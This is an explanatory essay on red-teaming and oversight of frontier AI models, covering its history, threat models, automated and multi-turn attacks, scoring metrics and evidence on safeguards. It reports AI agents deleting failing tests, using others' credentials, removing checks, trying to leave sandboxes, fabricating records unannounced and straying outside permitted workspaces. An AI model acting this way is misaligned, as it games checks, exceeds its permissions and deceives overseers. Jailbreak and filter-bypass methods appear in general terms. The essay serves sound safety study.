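# Red-teaming and oversight of frontier AI models: how they work, what they teach, and whether they are adequate to the risks

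## What is red-teaming of an AI model?

Red-teaming an AI model means trying, in a structured way, to make the model or the system around it fail, cause harm or show a dangerous ability, so that someone can report and fix the problem. Red-teamers may work for the model's developer, a government or an outside testing firm, and some are volunteers. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time, get most of the attention. Since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, red-teaming has become a normal step before release. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that developers cite it as proof of their public responsibility and regulators count on it to prevent harm, while the public knows very little about how anyone does it.

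### Why a trained model needs an adversary

Developers need red-teaming because of how they make these models. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, a program feeds the function some text, compares its prediction of the next word-piece with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The program repeats this over trillions of word-pieces. To predict chemistry papers well, the model has to learn some chemistry, even though no engineer specified that it should.

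In later stages, the developer gives the model questions and tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The model learns its manner of responding in these stages, including refusing certain requests. It also picks up habits that nobody planned, because training reinforces whatever scores well, which can differ from what the developer intended. For example, if the people scoring the answers like to be told they are right, flattering answers score higher.

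The developer ends up with a product whose behaviour nobody wrote down. Researchers can work out some of what happens inside a model from its parameters, but not nearly enough to list what it will do. They also can't test every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces allows 10^100 prompts of twenty pieces, and although most are gibberish, there are still far too many sensible ones to test. A sample of typical questions will show how the model responds to typical users, but an attacker keeps trying until something works, then uses it again or posts it online. Someone on the developer's side therefore has to search for these attacks in the same way first.

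### From war games to chatbots

Accounts differ on where the "red" in red-teaming comes from. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Gillespie and colleagues trace it to the Cold War, when the presumed enemy in American war games was the Soviet Union. The term itself is American, and Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, date its formal use by the US military to the 1960s at the latest.

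In the military, red teaming meant more than playing the enemy. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), written by a task force advising the US Secretary of Defense, counts any group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions as a red team. This includes devil's advocates and independent advisory boards as well as mock opponents. One of the longest-running examples was a Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for weaknesses the Soviet Union might exploit to threaten American missile submarines.

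The task force thought well of that programme, but the board's chairman called the department's overall record "mixed at best". In one missile-defence project, small groups of young officers and engineers, working without classified information, used commercial electronics to build countermeasures to American systems. Several of the countermeasures reached flight tests. The task force could not tell whether the project had much effect on the missile-defence programme.

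Computer security specialists took up the practice once many users began to share one machine. By 1972, "tiger teams" had got round the security controls of existing systems every time they tried (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). A panel advising the US Air Force concluded that patching the holes was difficult, expensive and probably futile. It wanted designers to start again from a small separate core, a "security kernel", that contained the security functions.

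A quarter of a century later, the break-ins were still succeeding. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes an exercise in which a National Security Agency red team, playing North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces, got into Defense Department networks with off-the-shelf equipment and seriously degraded military command and control. One of the team's leaders said afterwards that it had used only about 30% of what it had. This exercise led the department to set up its first joint cyber command in December 1998. The US standards agency NIST now defines a red team as "a group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" (quoted in *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks*, 2025).

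*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was an early proposal to apply all this to AI, and it also raised the question of how to get organisations to adopt the lessons. Developers of language models then tried several versions. Anthropic told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make its chatbot behave badly, and published a dataset of the 38,961 resulting attacks. DeepMind used one language model to write the provocations for another.

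In August 2023, leading AI companies opened their models to red-teaming by members of the public at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House, called it the first public red-teaming event of its kind. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight models, according to the organisers' report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. The organisers' press release, *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* (Business Wire), reports 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations on 21 challenges.

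That comes to about eight conversations per participant, each about nine messages long. This modest effort was enough to expose wide gaps in the models' safety systems, according to the trade publication CyberScoop. But Feffer and colleagues point out that crowds with limited time tend to pursue harms that are easy to produce, so harder ones may go completely untested. A later DEF CON challenge instead asked participants to find flaws that the model's published description had failed to capture. One-off tricks no longer sufficed, as a winner recounts in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

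### What counts as red-teaming

People who do red-teaming still disagree about what it is. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six exercises and a large research literature and found no consensus on scope, structure or the criteria for success.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, defines red-teaming in its 2023 brief *What is Red Teaming?* as a structured process of probing AI systems and products for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". This covers the data, servers and applications around a model as well as the text it produces. The definition omits the adversary, although the Forum mentions emulating real attacks when it describes red-teaming in cybersecurity. A chemist who asks a model harder and harder questions to see how much it can answer is therefore red-teaming under this definition,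 even without imitating an attacker.

After a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described a narrower usage. To many people, it reported, an AI red team is a group of testers who try to "break" a model by getting unwanted outputs from it. Participants generally agreed that the work involves adversarial methods, although some red-teamers, according to a footnote, think the term has come to cover safety tests in which nobody plays an attacker. This narrower usage still involves an adversary but leaves out most of the system around the model. It also doesn't clearly cover the chemist's work, which is elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. CSET found that people often use "elicitation" and "red-teaming" interchangeably.

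Because the term is ambiguous, a company's claim that it "red-teamed the model for biological risk" can mean either that experts measured what the model knows about pathogens or that attackers tried to get past its refusals, and the two support quite different conclusions.

Both usages also take the model as given, which Majumdar and colleagues object to. They say that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking that starts before anyone has built anything, and that AI companies have narrowed it to finding flaws in finished models. A red team in the Defense Science Board's sense could have asked whether the company should build the model.

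### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to do it. In one of the Forum's cases, Anthropic's 2023 work on biology, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months testing how much a model could help someone who wanted to cause harm. Refusals would have got in the way, so Anthropic taught the experts to jailbreak the model, which means writing inputs that get it to do what its safeguards should prevent, and gave them an interface without the monitoring that ordinary users face. The experts found that the model could sometimes produce detailed, accurate knowledge at expert level, though infrequently in most of the areas they studied.

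Propensity is what a model tends to do without being asked. Suppose a programmer tells a model to make a failing software test pass, and the model deletes the test. The model was clearly able to delete a file, and nobody had attacked it, so what matters is that it chose this route and how often it would do so again. DeepMind's work on its Gopher model is the closest example among the Forum's cases. A second model wrote questions, Gopher answered them, and an automated scorer picked out the answers that were offensive or leaked data. Because DeepMind selected questions that were likely to provoke a bad answer, the result shows that the tendency exists but gives little indication of how often ordinary users would encounter it.

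Safeguards are measures to prevent harm, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) describes a small example from DEF CON, where a participant, Ben Bowman, tricked a chatbot into revealing a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. Bowman was testing the instruction to keep the number secret, since the chatbot's ability to repeat a number was not in doubt.

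When a model fails to give a tester dangerous instructions, it can be hard to tell why. The model may lack the knowledge, its safeguards may have worked, or the tester may not have been very good. CSET suggests testing the model with and without its guardrails and comparing the results. Microsoft did something like this with GPT-4. More than 20 specialists first probed the raw model with no additional protections from Microsoft, and then more than 50 probed Bing Chat, the product built on it, with protections in place. The second round still found new risks, some of which presumably existed only once the model was inside a search engine.

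### How it differs from benchmarks, audits and monitoring

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Its great advantage is that anyone can run it on two models and compare the results. A red-teamer adjusts each attempt based on the model's last answer, and so finds problems that the benchmark's writer never thought of. But two teams will search differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Anthropic calls current red-teaming practice "more art than science" in the Forum's brief. The two methods can be used together. Microsoft used the failures its testers found by hand as seeds for larger datasets, which let it measure how common such failures were.

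An audit judges whether an organisation meets a standard. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier writers who insist that red-teaming "is not an audit", because treating it as one may lead people to share less about possible vulnerabilities. Engineers who expect to be judged have a motive to keep quiet about weaknesses they already suspect.

Live monitoring covers what happens after release, with real users and attackers. CSET notes that a red-team exercise tests a model at one moment, and that the model, its guardrails and the testers can all change afterwards. Majumdar and colleagues add that no amount of testing before release will anticipate every problem. But monitoring detects problems only after they have happened.

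### Oversight, and what it has to be adequate to

CSET points out that red-teaming only attempts to measure security and does not improve it. Any improvement has to come from someone who reads the findings and has the power to act on them. Red-teaming thus provides evidence for oversight, the larger set of checks by which people inside and outside a company observe, judge and can stop what a model or its developer does.

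Most existing oversight is incremental, meaning that people extend and correct it as tests and incidents reveal faults. OpenAI said that for GPT-4 it started with a guess about where the highest risks were, tested there, adjusted, and tested again as it added new protections.

Gillespie and colleagues find this worryingly familiar from social media, where companies also handled harmful content iteratively and in-house, at first with their own employees as judges. Companies that did this often underestimated the harm to women and to racial and ethnic minorities. A process that relies on people noticing faults will be slow to uncover the ones they miss.

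However, most of computing has managed with incremental repair. The 1972 Air Force panel wanted to end the cycle of patching by designing systems to be secure from the start, but according to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the market for secure computers later undercut efforts to build systems of very high assurance. Escaping the cycle looks even harder for language models, because a model's behaviour depends on all its parameters together, and nobody knows how to move the safety-relevant part into a small core and verify it.

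Whether such oversight is adequate depends on the risks it has to address, including how often failures happen and how severe they are. If a model goes wrong once in a million conversations and holds a hundred million a day, it goes wrong a hundred times a day. Most people would accept that for rude replies. For working instructions for a biological weapon, one success might be too many, although a single bad answer is rarely enough to build one. Anthropic argues in the Forum's brief that a model has to be precise and reliable across a whole series of tasks before it adds much to the danger. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right about 35% of the time, so a modest improvement at each step can greatly increase its chance of completing the whole series.

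A red-teaming exercise also depends on who the attacker is assumed to be. A bored teenager, a fraudster with a month to work and a state intelligence service will find different things. If the concern is the model's own tendencies, there may be no human attacker at all. Feffer and colleagues suggest that anyone planning an exercise ask what level of risk is acceptable and whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's. In the exercises they studied, testers were more commonly told to look for "harmful" behaviour in general, which answers neither question.

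## How is a red-team exercise on a frontier model carried out?

A red-team exercise starts with a threat model, which describes the harm the testers are looking for, who might cause it, and what that person can do. The organisers then choose a version of the model, recruit testers, collect and judge the model's answers, and pass the results to people who can fix the faults. Some of the choices made at each step can change the measured result tenfold, even when the model stays the same.

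### Choosing the harm and the attacker

OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers for its main releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company plans these campaigns. Ideally, each area of testing starts with a hypothesis about who could harm whom, and how. Staff rank the areas using early test results, the abilities they expect the new model to have, and the subjects that caused trouble with earlier models. For GPT-4 they prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own. For DALL-E 3 they worried more about misleading pictures and bias. Employees make the first choices because they have seen the model, and the outside experts can then add to the list.

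The person in the threat model can be an ordinary user who means no harm. Microsoft's red team also plays such users, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary user could have run into one of the stranger faults that OpenAI's testers found in GPT-4o, which sometimes answered in an imitation of the tester's own voice.

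A poor choice at this stage can make every later number misleading. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, give the example of a bank's chatbot. If most of the attacks have nothing to do with banking, the share that succeed is a poor guide to the bank's risk. They suggest calculating separate success rates for attacks within and outside the chatbot's subject.

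### Fixing the model, the access and the budget

A model goes through several versions on the way to release, and testers can attack any of them. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the developer will have to contain. But Ahmad and colleagues point out that early versions are harder to use and less helpful, so they can understate what the finished model can do, and later changes may make the findings obsolete. The released product has all its protections in place, including the staff and software that detect misuse and close accounts, but by then the public can use it too.

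Some tests leave safeguards out on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions that models in cybersecurity evaluations normally run without the released versions' safeguards. A high score in such a test shows how skilled the model is at hacking, but a customer using the released version might get much less hacking help from it.

The developer's instructions to the model also affect the results. Anthropic's Siren test leaves something useful just outside an AI agent's permitted workspace. Recent Claude models went or looked outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but in about 2% or fewer when their instructions described the boundary and the rules, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026).

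Organisers must also decide how testers will access the model. A consumer app comes closest to what real users experience. A programming interface lets testers send thousands of messages by script. OpenAI has also built an interface that shows several answers to the same prompt side by side. Who gets which kind of access depends partly on negotiation between developers and testers.

A red team's findings also depend on its time, skill and computing power. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests frontier models, includes on its *Red-Teaming & Evaluation* page a study of a model protected by several layers of filters. Conventional attacks succeeded 0% of the time in scenarios of catastrophic misuse, but an attack that the researchers designed to get past the layers one by one succeeded 71% of the time. A team without the resources to develop the second attack would have reported that the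 defence held.

### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

Domain experts can recognise a dangerous answer that a layperson would miss. Scientists, for example, examined how well OpenAI's o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments. Outside experts also reduce the conflict of interest that arises when a company tests its own models. Using more than one group helps even when all of them are good. After testing OpenAI's models for misbehaviour in simulated situations, Anthropic concluded that no single research team could explore all the worthwhile scenarios.

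Expert work is slow and expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues list some less obvious problems. The material can harm the testers psychologically. Some testers have a research or business interest in the product and gain from seeing it early. A jailbreak they discover is dangerous if it leaks. And as models improve and the stakes rise, judging how risky an answer is takes more knowledge, so fewer experts are qualified to do it.

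Microsoft's experience suggests that a red team can often break a system with simple methods, without doing mathematics on the model's parameters. This is one of eight lessons that Bullwinkel and colleagues draw. Another is that automation helps to cover more of the possible risks, but people remain crucial, for instance in judging harms that depend on culture or specialist knowledge.

Crowdworkers can supply many varied attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early exercise, in which crowdworkers produced Anthropic's dataset of 38,961 attacks. They attacked models of four types and three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The models that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training favours the ones they prefer, became harder to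 attack as they grew. The researchers found no trend with size for the other three types.

Those models are long out of date, and the trend may not have continued, but the design is still good. A crowd's success rate depends heavily on who is in it and how hard they try, and using the same crowd on every version at least let the researchers compare the versions with each other. However, crowdworkers can't check whether a plausible chemistry answer would work.

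Automated attackers can test a model with far more questions than people could write by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used a second model to question Gopher, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and collected tens of thousands of offensive replies. When they trained the question-writer by rewarding it for drawing offensive replies, it succeeded more often, but its questions became more alike. An automated attacker can exploit the same weakness thousands of times, so a high count of failures doesn't show that the exercise tested for a wide range of them.

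Later attack programs read the target's reply, revise the request and try again, or pursue several lines of attack at once and drop the ones that aren't working. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an AI agent, built by their security company Dreadnode, that chose among these methods. A human operator told it in plain English what to look for, and the agent ran the attacks, scored the answers and wrote up the findings.

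In one case study, an operator gave an agent 68 goals for attacking Meta's Llama Scout, including getting the model to produce malicious software and biased text. The agent combined three attack methods with five ways of presenting the request, one of which left it unchanged. In about three hours, the agent carried out 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 individual tries, and reported a success rate of 85%.

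The agent was impressively fast, but its target, Llama Scout, was not a frontier model. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that it is a mid-sized open model from April 2025, so the 85% is weak evidence about the best current systems. Dreadnode also did not formally compare its agent with expert human testers. Dheekonda told the publication that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, context-dependent deception, and finding new kinds of attack. The agent also sometimes refuses to run the tests because its underlying model classifies the operator's request as harmful. Dreadnode chose the attacking model for the case study partly with this in mind.

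A jailbreak agent starts from a list of things the target shouldn't say. In a late 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI describes "auditor agents" that look for less predictable ways a model might misbehave while doing its work. An auditor gives the model a task in a simulated environment and watches what it does. It then changes the task or the environment based on what it saw and tries again, with a large computing budget. OpenAI does this because some serious failures are too rare to turn up in ordinary use, or too damaging to wait for.

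The auditors found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and removing checks that blocked them. In other cases, models tried to get out of their sandbox (the closed-off space they were supposed to work in) to recover lost data, or made up replacement records without telling the user. When such a finding reveals a gap in OpenAI's existing tests, staff confirm it and turn it into a fixed test that they can run on every later model.

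The search alone, like DeepMind's questioning of Gopher, shows that a failure can happen but not how often, and OpenAI's post gives examples rather than rates. A fixed test produces a rate that staff can compare across models, but only for failures that someone has already found.

People still play a large part in such searches. For a study of harmful behaviour by AI agents, researchers at Anthropic devised situations where a failure would plausibly do damage, wrote them as simulated deployments, and ran them with Petri, the company's open-source auditing tool. They followed this with manual work.

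### Attacking over a whole conversation

Many tests still consist of one message and one answer. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) largely warns against relying on them. The company defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. It concedes that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

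People usually get harmful information out of a model bit by bit, and single-message tests can miss this. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company as saying that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". In one of Anthropic's examples, recounted by Business Standard, a user wants help to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question sounds harmless, but together they describe preparations for a romance scam.

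Prepared messages can't test well how a model responds to a scammer, since a real scammer would react to what the model said. Anthropic therefore has a second model play the user and reply to the tested model, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if any of its responses is inappropriate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has separate sections for single-message, ambiguous and multi-turn tests.

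Under this rule, a longer conversation will produce more failures even if the model is no more likely to fail at later turns. A model with an independent 2% chance of a bad answer at every turn will fail 2% of one-turn tests, about 10% of five-turn tests and about 33% of twenty-turn tests. Each turn has to be examined separately to find out whether the conversation itself makes the model more likely to fail. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tracks the share of safe responses turn by turn, continues after the first bad one, and separately measures how much pressure the user's messages apply. Safety declined over the conversations, apparently not just because the messages became more harmful or more effective.

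*CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, instead generates 1,300 new dialogues at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns) and reports a success rate for each length. The model playing the companion doesn't receive the test's criteria or the simulated user's instructions.

Multi-turn attacks don't always succeed more often than single-message ones. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with both, and for eight of them the success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points, in both directions. Against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, 34% of single-message attacks succeeded but only 8% of multi-turn ones. The two sets of attacks presumably differed, since the multi-turn rate could hardly be lower if the longer conversations began with the same messages and one bad answer counted as failure. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) adds that a model with a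 low average attack success rate can still be weak against a particular strategy.

### Judging the answers

The usual summary of all this is the attack success rate, which Srivastava and colleagues define as the share of attempts that produce a jailbroken response:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

They warn that the number from one session may differ in the next, because models answer with some randomness. Averaging over repeated sessions helps with that, but not with deciding what counts as a success or even an attempt.

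The simplest way to score an attack is to count it as failed if the model refuses and successful otherwise, but this can misjudge both outcomes. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) notes that a model can avoid refusing and still give an incomplete or technically useless answer that no judge would call harmful. Anthropic objects to treating every refusal as a good result, because a model that refuses every question about suicide scores well but turns away people in crisis who need a kind reply and directions to human help. The company wants testers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. In cybersecurity, for example, a model should refuse to carry out an attack but still explain how to defend against one.

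Someone then has to apply the rule to thousands of conversations, and that someone is usually another language model. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judge the same answers for harm. All three agreed on 87.2% of them. The OpenAI and Google models agreed on 89.8%, which sounds better than it is, because they called 78% and 79% of the answers harmful, and two judges handing out labels at random in those proportions would agree about 66% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

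κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.898 − 0.662) ÷ (1 − 0.662) ≈ 0.70

The judges' agreement was therefore about 70% of the way from chance to perfect. Their totals were still almost the same because their disagreements cancelled out. This is good enough for estimating the overall rate, but less so for an engineer who needs to know which answers to fix.

Judges can also agree and be wrong. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of training models to refuse harmful requests, finds that safety judges share a blind spot and concludes that this is a reason for audits that don't depend on those judges. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that a judge may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers, favour models from its own developer, or pass a harmful answer because it comes with a warning. The company recommends checking automated judges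 against human experts.

When a model takes actions instead of just talking, testers can sometimes score the results without subjective judgment. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots and uses hand-written rules to check whether the simulated world was ever in an unsafe state. It counts an episode as unsafe if the model carries out the dangerous action at any point, and separately reports how often a model that first refused complied after the operator pushed back.

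The Dreadnode study shows how much the definition of success can matter. Of the 674 attacks on Llama Scout, the judge classed 401 (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial ones and 253 as refusals. Full and partial jailbreaks together total 421, or 62%, but the study reports a success rate of 85%. The 85% matches the study's 573 "findings", of which 152 have low severity. Subtracting the 421 jailbreaks from the 573 findings also leaves exactly 152, so the reported rate apparently includes 152 answers that the judge had classed as refusals.

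Dheekonda and colleagues also give success rates of 96%, 100% and 100% for the three attack methods. These can't all be shares of the same 674 attacks, because the overall rate would then be at least 96%, not 85%. They may instead be shares of goals, each attacked several times. In addition, the same model served as both attacker and judge, so it scored its own attacks. The researchers acknowledge that automated scorers make mistakes, and their software lets a human reviewer overrule them. Even 59.5% is a terrible safety result for Llama Scout, but comparing the 85% with another team's stricter count would be badly misleading.

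### An invented example

In this invented example, a company wants to know whether its chatbot would help a petty fraudster run investment scams. The threat model is one person with an ordinary account, no technical training and a week to spare, who will rephrase a request when the chatbot refuses. Testers write 50 requests that such a person might make. An automated attacker then has ten separate conversations with the chatbot for each request, 500 in total. The version being tested has been trained to refuse harmful requests but lacks the finished product's output filter. The judge counts a conversation as a success only if the answer would actually help with the scam.

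It counts 40 successes, so the attack success rate is 40 ÷ 500, or 8%. The testers could just as honestly have reached any of the other figures in this table.

| What the testers change | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 of 500 conversations | 8% |
| The judge counts every answer that isn't a refusal | 120 of 500 conversations | 24% |
| A request counts as a success if any of its ten tries works | 15 of 50 requests | 30% |
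| The output filter is on | 10 of 500 conversations | 2% |
| The trained refusals are gone | 450 of 500 conversations | 90% |

If each try had the same 8% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%, and roughly 28 of the 50 requests would succeed. Only 15 (30%) did, because some requests worked repeatedly while the other 35 never worked. Testers therefore can't calculate the effect of more tries from the average rate alone and have to run them. The 30% is a better estimate than the 8% of how often a fraudster with a week to spend would get the one good answer they need.

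The judge's mistakes distort the measured success rate most when the safeguards work well. With the filter on, 10 of the 500 answers are harmful. A judge that caught all ten but also wrongly flagged 5% of the other 490 would report about 34 successes, or 7%, more than three times the true rate. The same 5% error would hardly affect the result for the version without refusals, where only 50 answers are harmless. Even a careful team's result can therefore be hard to compare with another company's.

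### Severity, reporting and repair

A success rate counts a rude joke the same as a working cyberattack, so testers also rate how serious each finding is. OpenAI's red-teamers usually record the conversation, the type of harm and a risk level, such as low, medium or high, with notes on how they chose it. The notes matter because an automated score can measure how fully the model complied without measuring how much damage would follow. In the Dreadnode study, detailed self-harm instructions and a job advertisement in gendered language both received the top score of 1.0, although the severity labels put the self-harm instructions in a higher class, "critical", along with 231 other findings. Help Net Security comments that a dashboard full of such findings is easy to mistake for security, and that the scarce skill becomes deciding which of them are real.

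Red-teamers then have to report their findings to people who can act on them, without giving attackers usable instructions. Ahmad and colleagues call for tight control of this information and responsible disclosure. Dreadnode published harmful outputs from Llama Scout word for word, and Dheekonda confirmed that he had not coordinated the publication with Meta beforehand.

A report can also contain too little detail to be useful. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish about dangerous capabilities, argues that the companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety and don't try hard enough to draw out what their models can do. Anthropic's November paper asks developers to state the statistical uncertainty and to describe their set-up fully enough for others to repeat the test.

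Before engineers fix a behaviour, someone has to decide whether it is a fault. At OpenAI, staff check whether an existing policy covers it, and if none does, they may write one or change what they want the model to do. Some fixes are straightforward. Testers of the first DALL-E systems got past the ban on sexual images by describing things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened the defence before release. For DALL-E 3, the company had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' own. A classifier then checked that the language model that passes prompts to the image generator either refused each one or rewrote it acceptably, a test OpenAI could easily repeat on later versions.

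Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, cited in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), describes a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before a developer decides whether to release a model. Repeating an old test on new models can also reveal setbacks. In February 2026, FAR.AI repeated a test of whether models would try to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation. The latest GPT and Claude models hardly ever complied on the extreme topics, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without any jailbreak, and FAR.AI judged that Gemini had got worse.

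A test also loses value with use, because once its questions get into training data, a model can pass by recognising them. Anthropic recommends new and varied material for this reason. The old prompts are still worth running because they show whether a particular fix worked. To find out whether the fix also holds against someone who phrases things differently, the developer needs testers who haven't seen the old prompts.

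## Do models become safer as red-team findings are fixed?

Developers defend the cycle of testing, repair and retesting as a way of learning. They argue that it should make each model harder to misuse than the last, even though nobody could have listed all the faults at the start.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an example of a successful fix. Before releasing this family of models in July 2026, the company used the equivalent of 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request. With the best one, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model, solved 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark despite its safeguards. After engineers added more safeguards, it solved 0% with the same jailbreak. The jailbreak itself hardly affected the model's skill, since with the blocking switched off it solved 83.0%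 of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

### An argument from public policy

Political scientists had this argument before AI companies did. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), Charles Lindblom compared two ways of making policy. Officials can list every goal and option, predict all the consequences and pick the best, or they can compare a few options close to current policy, try one and adjust. Lindblom thought that officials mostly do the second, which he called muddling through, and are right to, because nobody knows enough to do the first. When officials take a small step, they have less to predict, they can check their prediction against the result, and they can usually correct a mistake fairly quickly. He conceded that they may overlook excellent policies that are too different from the current one.

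Aaron Wildavsky applied similar reasoning to dangerous technologies in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to "trial without error", the demand that nobody try a technology until someone has shown that it will do no harm. People discover many dangers, and many remedies, only by trying things, so a society that forbids trials also loses that knowledge. Wildavsky accepted preventing dangers that people can predict well, but for other dangers he wanted society to invest in resilience, the ability to recover from surprises.

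AI companies call their version iterative deployment, which OpenAI describes as "starting conservatively and improving based on what we learn from real-world use". For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI began with cyber safeguards that block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It accepted that the safeguards would also hinder harmless users and promised to keep reducing that problem.

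This assumes that people notice the error, survive it and can still correct it, which may not be true once someone has released a pathogen. Red-teaming partly addresses this problem, because testers try to cause the error where it won't hurt anyone. The question is how much their findings improve the models.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known evidence of improvement comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that has been testing frontier models since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Expert red-teamers looked for a universal jailbreak in each that would get it to answer requests about misusing biology. They took 10 minutes to break the first system with an attack that was already public, but more than seven hours to break the second, because they had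 to invent a new attack.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The figure comes from only one pair of models. AISI does not name them or say that they came from the same company, so the comparison may not be a before-and-after test of one developer's repairs. The 10-minute result also depended on somebody having already published a suitable attack. But Xander Davies, whose team does this work at AISI, explains in a talk that the attackers were getting better too (*State of Jailbreaks*). If a more experienced team needed seven hours, the defences could have improved by more than a factor of 40.

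AISI attributes the improvement to added layers of defence, such as extra safety training and separate models that monitor conversations, and to companies working harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. It doesn't think models became harder to break simply by becoming more intelligent. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Davies says effort and investment have mattered far more than intelligence, though some people once expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to refuse.

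Companies have put more of that effort into some risks than others. Davies says his team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but about 10 minutes to break those against other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. AISI suggests that biology may be easier to defend partly because some dangerous requests have few innocent uses, so a filter can block them without annoying many legitimate users.

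AISI also found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. Attackers can share a jailbreak, so only one expert has to spend the seven hours developing it. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It also cautions that an answer to a forbidden question may be wrong, or unusable by someone without training.

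AISI makes the fairly modest claim that strong safeguards on the leading models can delay an ability from becoming widely available to criminals. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and other defenders can prepare. The delay is temporary because building a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, so sooner or later somebody will release one without good defences.

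### Thousands of hours against a classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen what goes into and comes out of Claude. They are trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 for getting past an early prototype and obtaining answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying, and none succeeded.

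However, the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. Anthropic built a less restrictive version and, in February 2025, invited the public to attack it for a week. By the company's count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

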